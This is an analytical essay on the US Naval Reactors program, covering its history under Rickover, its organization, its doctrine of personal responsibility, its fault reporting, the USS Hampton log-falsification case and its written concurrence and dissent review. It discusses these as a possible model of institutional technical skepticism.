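# The US Naval Reactors program as a model of institutionalized technical skepticism

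## Naval Reactors: what it does and how it is organized

Naval Reactors is the US government office responsible for the nuclear reactors that drive American warships, from the first research on a design to the disposal of the spent fuel. It is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Its official name is the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, which also covers the laboratories, shipyards, schools and suppliers that work under its direction. "Naval Reactors" is commonly used for either the headquarters or the whole program. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) lists 69 submarines and 12 aircraft carriers in the nuclear-powered fleet at the end of 2025. The program has operated reactors since 1953 and reports that it has never had a reactor accident.

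Because of that record, people often cite Naval Reactors as proof that an organization can make doubting its own work routine. Any engineer may doubt a weld, but it is harder to ensure that someone qualified questions every weld, even when the ship is late and the last hundred welds were fine. Did Naval Reactors achieve this, and if so, can other organizations copy it? NASA and the civilian nuclear industry have both borrowed from the model, and commercial AI companies could now do the same.

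### What "technical skepticism" means

As a working definition, technical skepticism means accepting a claim that something is safe only after competent people other than its author have tried to find fault with it and the reasons have been written down.

"Technical skepticism" is an outsider's label for a set of practices that the program describes one at a time. Mueller and colleagues list the program's core values under four headings: people rather than organizations get things done, technical excellence, integrity, and challenging what is possible. The closest any of these comes to institutional doubt is a pledge, under technical excellence, to keep pursuing a more thorough understanding of the work. Grouping the practices under a single label can make them look more like one deliberate design than they were.

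Technical skepticism overlaps with the better-known term "safety culture", which refers to shared attitudes, meaning whether people care about safety and feel able to raise a problem. The program does use the term "safety culture". NASA (2003), in a report on an exchange of safety practices with the Navy, quoted Admiral Frank Bowman, then the director, on the need for "a pervasive, enduring devotion to a culture of safety". Technical skepticism is narrower and easier to check. If engineers decide to keep a valve in service past its planned life, an inspector can ask who besides the proposer examined the decision, what objections they raised, and where the answers are. A workforce wholly devoted to safety could still fail that test if everybody trusted the valve expert.

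Researchers use the term "high-reliability organization" for one that runs hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than expected. The term doesn't specify the cause, which could be skepticism, generous margins in the hardware, or, for a while, luck. Naval Reactors' good record therefore isn't enough to show whether its habits of doubt produced it.

### How a pressurized-water reactor drives a ship

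Every US nuclear-powered warship now in service has a pressurized-water reactor. Inside the core, uranium atoms split, releasing heat and neutrons that split more atoms. Pumps push water through the core and around a closed, welded loop called the primary system, at a pressure high enough to keep the water from boiling. The hot water passes through steam generators, where its heat crosses a watertight boundary and boils the water in a second closed loop at lower pressure. The steam spins one set of turbines to turn the propellers and another to make the ship's electricity, then condenses into water and returns to the steam generators.

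The two loops never mix, so radioactive water does not reach the turbines. The cycle also needs no air. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), food for the crew is the main limit on how long a submarine can stay submerged.

The primary water also steadies the reactor. It slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones. If the core gets hotter, the water expands, slows fewer neutrons, and the rate of fission falls. If the turbines draw more steam, the water comes back cooler and denser, and the power rises to match. The reactor can therefore follow changes in demand without an operator acting immediately, which is a large part of what engineers mean by "inherently stable".

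The control rods, which contain material that absorbs neutrons, allow a faster or more drastic change. In a rapid shutdown (a "scram"), the rods go fully into the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. An operator can order a scram, or a protection circuit can trigger one when it detects a reading outside its limits.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Splitting uranium atoms leaves fragments, many of them radioactive, which go on decaying and giving off heat regardless of where the control rods are. Just after a shutdown from a long run at full power, this decay heat is around 6 or 7 percent of the full-power figure. It falls to between 1 and 2 percent after an hour and about half a percent after a day. A reactor that makes 100 megawatts of heat at full power would still produce more than 6 megawatts just after shutdown and about half a megawatt the next day, which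 is enough to boil away the cooling water and damage the fuel if nothing carries the heat off. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, decay heat melted much of the core after the reactor had shut down.

A crew therefore can't make a reactor safe just by switching it off. Switching it off at sea also causes problems, because the ship depends on the reactor for propulsion and the crew for air, water and heat.

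### From Oak Ridge to Nautilus

In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made it solely responsible for developing atomic energy. That year the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and several other officers and civilians to the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn how reactors worked. Rickover had run the Electrical Section of the Bureau of Ships, the Navy's ship-design organization, during the war. Ross Gunn, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory, had proposed nuclear propulsion for submarines in 1939, but Rickover turned the idea into an organization. *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power* (Clare, 2026) goes too far in crediting him with the first push for a nuclear power program. It also credits Rear Admiral Earle Mills with protecting Rickover, who was gifted but offended many people.

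Under the new law the Commission controlled reactors, but the Navy controlled ships, so building a nuclear submarine required both organizations. Rickover solved this by holding a post in each. On 4 August 1948 the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch, known as Code 390, inside the Bureau of Ships and put him in charge of it. By 1949 he had negotiated an agreement between the Navy and the Commission under which he directed the work for both. He could then make a request for the Navy and act on it for the Commission.

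He pursued two designs at once. In 1949 his group contracted with Westinghouse to develop the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh and work there on a pressurized-water reactor. In 1950 it engaged General Electric, at the Commission's Knolls laboratory in Schenectady, New York, to study whether a reactor cooled by liquid metal could drive a ship. The program also built full-sized prototypes on land. The first crew of the submarine Nautilus began nuclear training at Bettis in July 1952, two and a half years before they needed it.

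On 17 January 1955, Nautilus entered the Thames River in Connecticut and her commander signaled that she was under way on nuclear power (Williams, 2026, *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*). Seawolf followed in 1957 with the liquid-metal reactor, which worked at sea until the ship's first refueling. By then the Navy had operated both designs and preferred pressurized water, which it used for every later nuclear warship. Rickover's group also used pressurized water ashore, developing the Shippingport station in Pennsylvania with the Duquesne Light Company. Shippingport began operating in 1957, and Mueller and colleagues describe it as the world's first full-scale nuclear plant solely for producing electricity.

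### The director and the law

Rickover ran the program for more than 33 years, until his forced retirement in 1982. For most of that time the arrangement depended on agreements between agencies and on his standing with Congress. On 1 February 1982 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which set out the program's responsibilities and the director's powers.

A later president can revoke an executive order. Congress protected the order's terms from revocation by writing them into law, first in Public Law 98-525 of October 1984 and again in Public Law 106-65 of October 1999. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* page cites both laws as the program's legal basis. The 1999 act also created the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that manages nuclear weapons and now includes Naval Reactors. These laws make the program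 responsible for research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal, and for selecting and training the people involved.

The director is a four-star admiral, the Navy's highest peacetime rank, and serves an eight-year term, which NASA described as the longest chartered tenure in the military. Like Rickover, he holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. His Navy office is part of Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains ships, but he also reports to the Chief of Naval Operations and can go directly to the Secretary of the Navy. In the Department of Energy, he is a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration and, according to a Naval Reactors briefing, has direct access to the Secretary of Energy. If an official in either department tries to overrule him on a reactor question, he can take the matter to both secretaries.

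Admiral William Houston relieved Admiral James Caldwell as director on 10 January 2024, according to the U.S. Navy's *Secretary Del Toro Presides Over Naval Reactors Change of Command* (2024). Houston told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that he was in his third year as director (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026). A full term would end in January 2032.

The long term makes sense because the reactor plant of a Virginia-class submarine has to last 33 years without refueling, and an officer who changes jobs every two or three years will have moved on long before the effects of a poor decision appear. But the rule doesn't guarantee that a director stays for the full term. Bowman and his successor, Kirkland Donald, each served eight years, while John Richardson, who took over in 2012, left in 2015 to become Chief of Naval Operations.

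### Headquarters, field offices and contractors

The headquarters is small for what it controls. In 2003 NASA counted about 380 people there, 300 of them engineers. Twenty-five section heads reported directly to the director. Below them there were generally at most two more levels, a group head and then the cognizant engineer, who was the named engineer responsible for a particular component, system or decision. Including the heads of field offices and contractors, about 40 people had a direct line to the director. Everyone in the management hierarchy, including the director of public communications, had technical training in nuclear engineering or a related field.

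These facts come from the program itself, though NASA wrote the description. Storm Kauffman, the program's director of reactor safety and analysis, helped develop the descriptive chapter and verified it. The chapter is therefore a good guide to the program's formal structure, but a weaker guide to how the organization works under strain.

The sections on the chart overlap on purpose. This matters a good deal for skepticism because several groups, rather than one, examine the same problem, each with different concerns. Some sections cover a type of component, some a whole system, and some a class of ship. A problem with a part that handles fluid goes to the component section, the fluid systems section and the project officer for the affected ship, and possibly to the materials and reactor safety groups too.

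Another 240 headquarters staff were permanently stationed in field offices, with about 70 at each of the two main laboratories and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. Senior people from Washington run these offices and often return to Washington afterwards to fill the top technical posts.

The 2003 counts are old, and they are better evidence of the program's shape than of its present size. The shape seems to have lasted. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program still describes a small headquarters that makes all major technical decisions, with representatives on site to monitor the work. The money points the same way. In the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the request comes to $2.39 billion, of which about $76 million goes to the Washington headquarters and $20 million to the laboratory field office, roughly 4 percent between them. (The Navy pays for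 other parts of the program out of its own budget, so this is only a rough proportion.)

Most of the program's people work at the Naval Nuclear Laboratory, which consists of the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, a training and prototype site in New York, and a facility in Idaho that examines spent fuel. Their combined staff has grown from about 5,500 in 2003 to nearly 8,000. The government owns Bettis and Knolls, which do only naval reactor work, but contractors operate them. In 2003 a Bechtel subsidiary ran Bettis and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Knolls; today Fluor Marine Propulsion runs both. The director can ask either laboratory for an independent technical assessment. It seems possible that the two laboratories disagree less freely under one employer than they would under rival ones.

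A separate prime contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, engineers and buys major components. Two private and four public shipyards, with about 70,000 employees, build and maintain the ships. In 2003 the prime contractors were paid their costs plus a fixed fee, with no incentive or bonus payments to lose by reporting a problem that delayed the work. Component suppliers, by contrast, typically had fixed-price contracts, under which extra work reduces the supplier's profit.

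### Doing the work and regulating it

Naval Reactors regulates its own work. According to the Department of Energy, the program's mission includes developing and maintaining the Navy's reactors as well as "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" for reactor safety and radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power stations, does not license naval reactors.

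Naval Reactors both holds technical authority (the power to set requirements and to grant or refuse exceptions) and checks compliance, which is unusual even within the Navy. NASA published a chart of the main hazards on a submarine and the offices responsible for each. It shows two offices dividing these jobs for flooding, while Naval Reactors does both for a reactor plant accident.

The argument for this arrangement is that the people who enforce the standards know the plants as well as anyone, and they don't have to extract information from a company with reasons to withhold it. The argument against it is that nobody outside the program can stop a reactor from running because its safety analysis is poor. Most of the technical requirements are also classified, so few outsiders could judge the analysis. The Environmental Protection Agency and state officials inspect the laboratory sites,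 but only under laws on air, water and hazardous waste.

Naval Reactors has set stricter radiation limits than federal rules required, but it has also relaxed one. In 1967 it limited its workers to 5 rem a year (the rem is a unit of radiation dose), when federal rules still allowed 3 rem in a single quarter. Mueller and colleagues point out that the federal annual limit of 5 rem took effect only in 1994. In 2022 the program dropped its own quarterly limit of 3 rem because it judged that strict local controls reduced the need for it. The change looks harmless, since civilian rules have no such limit and nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979, but the program was relaxing a limit on its own work.

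## Personal responsibility and the reporting of faults

An organization that regulates itself depends on its own people to find and admit faults. Rickover tried to ensure that they did by making one identifiable person responsible for each piece of work.

Rickover held that only individuals can be responsible. In a short text that NASA reprinted, he explained that a person can share responsibility without having less of it, delegate it and still have it, or disclaim it without getting rid of it. Ignorance is no escape either. He concluded that if you cannot "point your finger at the man who is responsible" after a failure, nobody was ever really responsible.

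Suppose an engineer approves a repair to a pump, and her group head and section head both agree. In Rickover's view, each of the three is fully responsible for the decision, even though each might naturally feel only a third of the responsibility and relax a little because two other people have looked.

Rickover accepted sharing that adds people without relieving anybody of responsibility, as in the pump repair. He seems to contradict this in a 1979 article for a magazine for federal managers, reprinted in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* (Yang, 2025), where he claimed that "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible". But he was criticizing committees, and programs cut into parts with nobody in charge of the whole, because they divide the responsibility up.

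Rickover's idea of responsibility differs from blame, which is a judgment after a failure that somebody did wrong. Responsibility begins when a person takes the job, and it applies even when nothing fails. An engineer responsible for a pump has to know its condition, look for trouble and act on it. If the pump breaks because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, she may deserve no blame, but she still has to explain the failure and fix it. Rickover's test, whether someone can point a finger at the person responsible when something goes wrong, does come close to blame, though, and a sailor who hears it may not notice the difference.

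Legal liability determines who must pay or face a court. A company can insure against it or transfer it to another company by contract, but no contract can transfer the kind of responsibility Rickover meant.

Collective responsibility means holding a committee, crew or company responsible as a whole. That can be fairer when many small acts combine into a failure that nobody involved could have foreseen, and Rickover's account is weakest in such cases. As far as he addresses them in the 1979 article, he says somebody must be in charge of the whole effort and answer for how the parts combine. At Naval Reactors, that person is the director.

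### An owner for each matter

When a laboratory or shipyard sends headquarters a technical recommendation, it goes to the cognizant engineer for that component or system. The engineer consults more experienced colleagues and then writes the reply, which other specialists must agree to or oppose in writing. Because cognizant engineers rank below the section and group heads, the person who drafts the decision is usually the one who knows the equipment in most detail. Cognizant engineers are also expected to join the teams that audit work against their requirements, so they see whether a shipyard can follow those requirements.

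The program expects engineers to remain responsible for their decisions for the rest of their careers. An engineer who accepts a seal that will last ten years may still be there when it wears out. Rickover thought that people who treat a job as a stepping stone neglect its long-term results, and that their subordinates notice and stop caring too. This only works if people stay, and in 2003 new headquarters engineers committed to five years, after which the program offered the best of them permanent positions. NASA found that the program also encouraged engineers to write "Why?" documents, which record the reasons behind a technical choice for use after the engineers leave.

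Ownership can also work against skepticism, because people defend what they own. Rickover warned that a manager who has spent years on a project becomes possessive about it and finds it hard to admit that it is failing. He wrote that the manager must then be willing to end the project, because he is a trustee for the government. An engineer therefore has to care about a design as an owner would while still judging it impartially, which is hard for one person to do.

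Crews have a personal stake in the soundness of their plants. Sailors live beside the same reactor for two or three years, and the Navy assigns a crew to a new ship years before its reactor first runs. They have less interest in the plant's condition 20 years later, when other people will be on board.

The program also keeps engineers responsible for the safety of what they propose. A Reactor Safety and Analysis section at headquarters carries out the safety analyses and comments on proposals that affect safety. Its head manages no equipment and is therefore under less pressure to trade safety for lower cost. But the section has no veto, and its approval doesn't relieve the engineer of responsibility. If the two disagree and their managers can't settle it, the director decides, as he would in any other technical dispute. The laboratories have safety committees that work in much the same way,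 commenting on proposals without approving or rejecting them.

Naval Reactors makes engineers responsible for the safety of their own work on the reasoning that they may check it less carefully if they know a safety office will catch their mistakes. The drawback is that reactor safety specialists can be overruled on safety questions. Whether that is acceptable depends on the director who hears the dispute and on how well the lower-level engineers understand the hazards. The approach would be riskier in an organization whose engineers understood them less well.

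### What the contracts reward

The prime contractors' fixed fees protect people who report faults. In a hypothetical case, a contractor expects to spend $100 million on a job for a $5 million fee, and one of its engineers finds a doubtful weld that will cost $2 million to redo. Under a fixed-fee contract, the government pays the $2 million and the company still earns its $5 million. If the contract instead cut the fee by 20 cents for every dollar of overspending, reporting the weld would cost the company $400,000.

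A fixed fee makes it easier for the contractor to report faults honestly, but it also leaves the contractor with little financial reason to save money, so the government loses some efficiency. The contractor may still hesitate to report a fault, because it will want the next contract and may worry about looking careless.

Component suppliers on fixed-price contracts would have to pay the $2 million themselves. The program monitors its critical suppliers, which numbered 30 to 35 in 2003, through inspectors from the Defense Contract Management Agency, the Pentagon office that oversees contractors' work. Naval Reactors had these inspectors chosen individually for their knowledge and experience, and they took technical direction from its field offices rather than from their own headquarters. Inspection partly makes up for the contract's failure to encourage suppliers to report faults, but inspectors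 can't watch every weld.

### Letters to the director

Rickover distrusted management information systems, which he called gimmicks. He required key people throughout the program to write to him regularly in plain English about the problems they had found, what they were doing about them, and what help they needed from him.

The practice continued after Rickover's death. In 2003 the heads of field offices, their technical assistants and the general managers of the prime contractors wrote to the director every two weeks. Many managers one level below wrote every four weeks. The heads of field offices and contractors also spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks. The captain of a nuclear-powered ship wrote every quarter while the ship was operating and every month while it was in for maintenance.

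Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program slides from about the same time show a fleet of 82 nuclear-powered ships. Their captains alone would have sent the director at least 328 letters a year, or more than six a week.

The letters are valuable partly because they overlap. The manager of a laboratory and the head of the field office there each write about the same work, and neither controls what the other includes. If the manager leaves out a cracked pipe, the director may learn of it from the field office and then ask why the manager kept quiet. Each writer must also discuss the letter's subject with the responsible engineer at headquarters, so that the person who can fix the problem doesn't hear of it last.

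Naval Reactors has no field office on a ship at sea. The captain reports by letter on the crew's training and other matters, but the letter includes only what he knows and chooses to tell. He may also leave the drafting to the engineer officer, who runs the department that the report mostly covers. In Atomic Insights' *Admiral Rickover's Final Testimony to Congress*, a former submarine engineer officer recalled writing at least half a dozen of these quarterly reports, which officers still called "Rickover Letters" years after Rickover's death.

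### How the program handles a fault

The letters give the director a general picture, while separate reports cover particular events. Crews and other operators must report deviations from normal operating conditions, including any case in which equipment, a system or a person did not perform as expected. The threshold is low enough that even a problem with training or paperwork can lead to a report.

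The program sorts problems by severity into a pyramid. Common, minor deficiencies are at the bottom, followed by near misses, then incidents, with a reactor accident at the peak. A ship's captain or the head of a facility must report every incident directly to the director. Managers normally hold a formal review of a near miss, and headquarters takes part in some of these reviews. Crews must also examine events too small for a formal report. Outside examiners later read the records of these inquiries to judge how well the crew assesses itself.

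The program adapted the pyramid from H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance investigator who estimated that 300 harmless accidents and 29 minor injuries occurred for every major injury. The theory is that removing small problems prevents large ones. In training, future captains hear one instructor talk about megacuries of radioactivity and another about picocuries, which are smaller by a factor of 10<sup>18</sup>. The lesson is to worry about the picocuries. For instance, the program treats radioactive contamination on somebody's skin as a significant event.

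A weakness of Heinrich's theory is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. BP's Texas City refinery reported few injuries in the period before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Preventing falls and cut fingers had done little to control flammable liquid. This criticism applies less to the naval version because many of the small events are faults in running the reactor plant itself, but a low count of deficiencies still can't show that a serious one is unlikely.

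If a sailor opens the wrong valve during a test and a colleague closes it before anything changes, the people involved meet as soon as possible for what the program calls a critique. They establish what happened and in what order, and agree on immediate corrections, such as stopping the test. According to NASA, the emphasis is "wholly on fact finding, not on assigning blame".

For the most significant events, senior managers then usually hold another meeting on the underlying causes, which they classify as procedures, material, personnel or design. An event can have several causes. A sailor's error counts as personnel, but the procedure may also have given the wrong valve number, or two valves with similar labels may have sat side by side. The managers must then ask why the procedure was wrong or the labels were alike. Otherwise they could easily stop at "personnel", since nearly every event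 involves something a person did.

The ship then proposes how to prevent a repeat, and headquarters engineers review the proposal with particular care. Other ships and sites receive the report so they can look for the same fault. Somebody must carry out the correction, track it and later check that it worked. If sailors still confused valves after the ship put new labels on them, for example, the matter would stay open.

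### Reasons to hide a fault

All of this depends on people being willing to report faults, and the main objection to personal responsibility is that it makes them less willing. A sailor who must answer personally for a fault, and whose promotion depends on having few of them, may think it better to hide it. An organization that blamed nobody might hear about more faults.

The program says it treats reporting a fault as part of a person's responsibility and keeps fact-finding separate from punishment. Bowman (2003), in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, told Congress that the program expected anyone at any level to raise concerns. Sites must also list their own weaknesses before an audit, and headquarters marks them down for problems they missed.

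There is some evidence that people do report faults. Operators of the program's land-based reactors filed some 12,000 event reports, and the government auditors who sampled them in 1991 found mostly trivial matters such as blown fuses. People afraid of reporting would hardly have filed so many. But these sites are an easier test than ships at sea, because they had field offices and constant visitors, so an unreported fault had a fair chance of coming to light anyway.

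### USS Hampton

The attack submarine Hampton finished a seven-month Pacific deployment in September 2007. Its technicians had to test the water that cools the reactor, because poor water chemistry corrodes metal and a rise in the water's radioactivity can be an early sign of damaged fuel. The technicians had skipped tests and falsified the logs to show them as done.

The accounts differ on how long the falsification lasted. *Nuclear sub crew faked its inspection records*, an Associated Press story in the Deseret News in October 2007, reported more than a month of missed daily checks. When the Navy released its investigation in March 2008, Fox News' *11 aboard Navy sub disciplined for fraud cheating* reported false entries for weekly chemical tests as far back as November 2006. The stories may concern different tests, or the investigators may have found more as they went on. The Navy found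 no damage to the reactor core.

Nobody on board seems to have reported the missed tests. The edschweppe blog quoted a *Navy Times* account from autumn 2007, in which the submarine force commander, Vice Admiral Jay Donnelly, credited the discovery to a chief petty officer from the squadron, the shore command above the ship. The chief came aboard for routine inspections, noticed irregularities and investigated further. At the time, the crew was preparing for its Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination, the periodic outside test of a nuclear ship's crew and records. An unnamed source told the newspaper that the officer in charge of the technicians had known about the missed tests.

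The Navy punished six people at first and ten by early November. In the end it disciplined four officers and seven enlisted sailors, some of them for cheating on qualification exams, which the investigators also uncovered. It dismissed the captain and the chief engineer.

The captain's dismissal fits Rickover's doctrine, under which the captain was still responsible for the tests he had delegated. These accounts contain no claim that the captain knew about the false logs. Rear Admiral Joe Walsh, who commanded submarines in the Pacific, faulted him for failing to discover the crew's misconduct for more than a year.

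The investigators also found that one officer, whose identity the Navy blacked out, had kept up "an appearance of ignorance" about the violations so that he could deny responsibility. *USS Hampton Investigation Report Released* (2008), a post by a former submarine engineer officer, quoted the finding. Rickover's text rules out that excuse, but people still try it. Holding officers responsible for everything below them encourages the conscientious ones to look harder for problems, but it gives those who expect to escape punishment by pleading ignorance a reason to avoid finding out.

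It is less clear that fear caused the first false entry. Donnelly, speaking before the investigation ended, thought the group had been "pushing the easy button" to avoid long hours and hard work. On his account, the sailors were covering up skipped work rather than a fault in the reactor. In *USS Hampton* (2007), the same blogger accepted that integrity had failed but wanted the Navy to ask why a whole division would skip this requirement, and whether the checks could take less time or happen less often. Slow wear inside the plant would also have been mostly a later crew's problem, so living beside the reactor gave these sailors less reason to care about the tests than it might seem.

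Fear could help explain why the falsification continued, whatever started it. Walsh found that the captain had set "unachievable standards", was intolerant of failure and berated people in public. He concluded that these and other failures of leadership contributed directly to the problems. A technician who admitted to one missed sample would have had to face that captain, and each false entry after the first made the consequences of admitting it worse.

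The Hampton case gives the program's reply some support. The Navy punished the submarine's sailors for falsifying records and cheating, and there is no sign that it punished anyone for admitting a mistake. An organization can forgive honest errors while punishing people who falsify logs, and it probably has to punish them, because engineers can't analyze a plant from invented numbers.

But the reply also depends on sailors believing that honesty is safe, and on the Hampton they had good reason to doubt it. A critique separates facts from blame by dealing with them on separate occasions, but on a ship the same captain receives the facts, evaluates the crew and can punish them. Commercial aviation separates reporting from punishment more firmly. American pilots can report their own errors to an agency that has no power over their licenses and that removes their names before sharing what it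 learns. A submarine crew of about 140 could hardly keep such reports anonymous, but a sailor could at least report to someone other than the captain.

So the Hampton case does not support the program's reply, at least as a description of what happens under a harsh captain. One ship does not show that the whole fleet hides its faults, and Donnelly said in November 2007 that he had no sign of a problem on that scale elsewhere. After a cheating ring came to light in 2010 on another submarine, the Memphis, a crew member filed a complaint with the Navy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'* reported an official recommendation to close the complaint as unsubstantiated. Some former officers, however, regarded the Memphis as an extreme case of shortcuts that sailors also took on other submarines.

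Fear of speaking up appeared again in an investigation of exam cheating in 2014, described in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 33*. Seven sailors said they had not reported the cheating because they feared repercussions. The sailor who finally came forward had hesitated because he thought so many people were involved.

The letters to the director didn't reveal the problem on the Hampton either. If the captain kept to the usual schedule, he wrote about three of them between November 2006 and September 2007, but he couldn't have reported what his crew had kept from him. Someone from outside the crew found the problem by comparing its records with what he would expect to see. Rickover had allowed for this in 1979, when he wrote that he wanted an independent source to check his own work because dedicated people make mistakes and many people are less than fully dedicated.

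## Independent review and written dissent

Rickover wanted an independent check on engineers' decisions as well as on crews' records. The main check is what the program calls concurrence, the formal agreement that specialists give or withhold before a decision goes out. NASA described the steps in 2003, and a fictional proposal to change one valve illustrates them.

### A change to a valve

Imagine a valve that a submarine's crew can close to cut off a leaking section of the primary system. The seal around its stem drips, and sailors take a small dose of radiation whenever they tighten it. One of the two laboratories proposes a seal made of a different material. The new seal doesn't drip, but it grips the stem harder, so the valve closes in 8 seconds instead of 6. The ship's safety analysis assumes that the valve closes within 10 seconds.

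The laboratory's own experts in each relevant field review the idea first. They must reach a recommendation without asking headquarters in advance whether it will agree. Otherwise they could find out what headquarters wanted and recommend that, and headquarters would not get an independent opinion.

One laboratory engineer objects. Her colleagues heated the seal for several weeks to imitate aging, and it passed. She thinks years of opening and closing will roughen it in a way that heat does not, and that the valve may eventually take more than 10 seconds. The recommendation must include her view and the laboratory's reasons for not following it. Because her objection concerns reactor safety, the laboratory's general manager must also hear about it. The author then sends the letter to everyone with an interest in it at both laboratories and at headquarters, so her objection reaches people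 who don't work for her boss.

At headquarters, the cognizant engineer for the valve asks several groups for comments and sends questions back to the laboratory. He can approve the change, approve it with comments, or reject it. He writes the reply he thinks headquarters should send and circulates it to reviewers in a form the staff call a "tissue". The tissue is his best effort rather than a rough draft, so the reviewers have a finished argument to attack.

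The engineer draws up two lists, one of people who must concur and one of people who only receive copies, so he has some control over who checks his work. Suppose he sees the new seal as a way to stop a drip. He lists specialists in materials, fluid systems and electrical equipment, and sends the Reactor Safety and Analysis section only a copy. Anyone who receives a copy can ask him to add a name to the first list, and project officers, who look after particular ships, have a specific duty to check for missing reviewers. The project officer remembers that the valve's closing time appears in the safety analysis, and asks the engineer to move the safety section to the first list.

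A pink copy of the letter goes to the director at the same time. Bowman told Congress in *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* that this practice dated to July 1949 and that he still received a copy of every recommended action before it went out. If the director questions a letter, it goes on hold until the author, usually with his section head, has cleared it with the director. The director can also bring in specialists whom the author left out. He sees the proposal while people are still arguing about it, when it is easier to change than after a shipyard has ordered the parts.

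Each engineer who concurs must be satisfied that the action is sound, both in his or her own discipline and overall. The materials specialist checks whether the new seal could release chlorides, which can crack stainless steel. Because she also has to judge the whole action, she shouldn't sign if she thinks the valve will close too slowly, even though timing isn't her field.

Reviewers take their concerns to the author first. The materials specialist may agree once the author adds a limit on chlorides. But if the author decides to fit a stronger motor to speed up the valve, the electrical specialist who signed last week has a new change to review. After a substantial change, the author must go back to the people who have already concurred or recirculate the whole letter with another pink copy.

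Suppose the safety section's reviewer shares the laboratory engineer's worry about wear and won't concur. The section heads try to settle the matter but can't. The reviewer writes a dissent, and the director discusses it and the proposed letter with both sides. He can ask for more evidence, such as a test that opens and closes the valve thousands of times, or he can decide immediately. He might approve the seal for one ship and have the crew time the valve every year.

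When a change substantially affects what crews do, the section that includes experienced operators on shore duty must also concur. Headquarters sometimes has one ship try a new procedure under controlled conditions before issuing it to the rest. Even after headquarters has answered, it expects the laboratories and shipyards to object if they find a technical fault in the answer.

All of this takes place by letter. A telephone call counts as official only if somebody writes it up, and in 2003 nobody could authorize an action by email. Rickover thought that "nothing so sharpens the thought process as writing down one's arguments", because gaps that people miss in conversation are obvious on the page. Like the "Why?" documents, the letters help later engineers. If the valve slows down after 12 years, they can find out who predicted it and why the director went ahead.

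An obvious drawback of independent review is delay. Urgent equipment problems follow a separate route, which still includes the necessary reviews and a written record. When time is short, headquarters may impose a cautious restriction and relax it after a fuller analysis. It doesn't usually save time by granting exceptions. According to a Department of Energy summary of a hearing on safety oversight (DOE, 2003), headquarters approves all design details and procedures, and waivers are extremely rare. If a valve took 11 seconds and missed its limit, the laboratory would have to fix the valve or make the case for a different limit.

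### Other layers of review

Headquarters doesn't normally recheck all of a laboratory's calculations in depth. When it wants that done, it can give the job to the other laboratory. For a new design, headquarters chooses one laboratory to lead, and the other reviews the detailed design and leads on some of the components. Few people outside the program know enough about naval reactors to do this work, but an engineer at the second laboratory knows the subject and didn't write the calculation being checked. The arrangement was probably a stronger check in 2003 than it is now, because one contractor now runs both laboratories.

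The Reactor Safety and Analysis section takes part in concurrence as an equal participant, without a veto. Its safety analyses cover two broad groups of accidents: those in which the reactor produces too much power and those in which the water carries away too little heat. The valve matters to the second group because a prolonged leak can leave the core short of water.

Bowman gave the section the further purpose of verifying that the program was not "normalizing" threats to safety. People normalize a threat when they get used to a warning sign because nothing bad has followed. If the valve takes a quarter of a second longer each year, an engineer who compares each result with the previous one may never see a reason to act, but a safety specialist who compares them with the original 6 seconds is more likely to see one.

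Such a section needs enough capable people to be effective. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, told Congress that NASA's safety organization was "on paper, perfect" but had too few people to have much influence (Los Angeles Times, 2003). Bowman described his own safety section as small, so its influence would have depended on how good its people were and how seriously the director took them.

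The laboratories' safety committees consist of experts from outside the line organization, which is made up of the people who do and manage the work. The committees review major changes and other decisions that could affect safety, and would probably look at the new seal. They can only comment, and if the design group won't accept a comment, the general manager decides.

Suppose the letter tells shipyard mechanics to time the valve after they fit the new seal. In a later audit, the cognizant engineer watches them do it as a member of the audit team, typically alongside a senior executive. An ordinary auditor with a checklist could confirm that they had written down a time. The engineer might also notice that they start the stopwatch late because the switch is in another compartment, and he can rewrite the instruction. But he wrote the instruction he is checking them against, so he may be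 slow to notice if it is wrong.

About 20 senior headquarters staff take part in a broad audit of each nuclear shipyard and training site every two years, and the director presents the findings. Field offices audit much more often. In the early 1990s, congressional auditors counted 919 formal audits by field offices at the laboratories over three years, about six a week, compared with 28 by headquarters.

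The safety section also sends classified reports on its analyses of new reactor designs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and to the Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. According to NASA, their reviews were the only external safety assessments of the propulsion plants.

### What the reviewers are independent of

A reviewer can be independent of the author, having had no part in the proposal; of the schedule and budget, so that a delay doesn't count against him; or of the organization, with a career and chain of command outside it.

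Review at Naval Reactors is largely independent of the author. In the valve example, people from several disciplines who had no part in designing the seal must agree to it or explain why they don't, and others at the laboratories can also object.

The review is only partly independent of the schedule and budget. The laboratories are paid fixed fees, so they lose no bonus if the seal is late, and the head of the safety section has no equipment of his own to deliver. But the reviewers include the project officers, who have to consider the ship's schedule, and the director is responsible for the budget.

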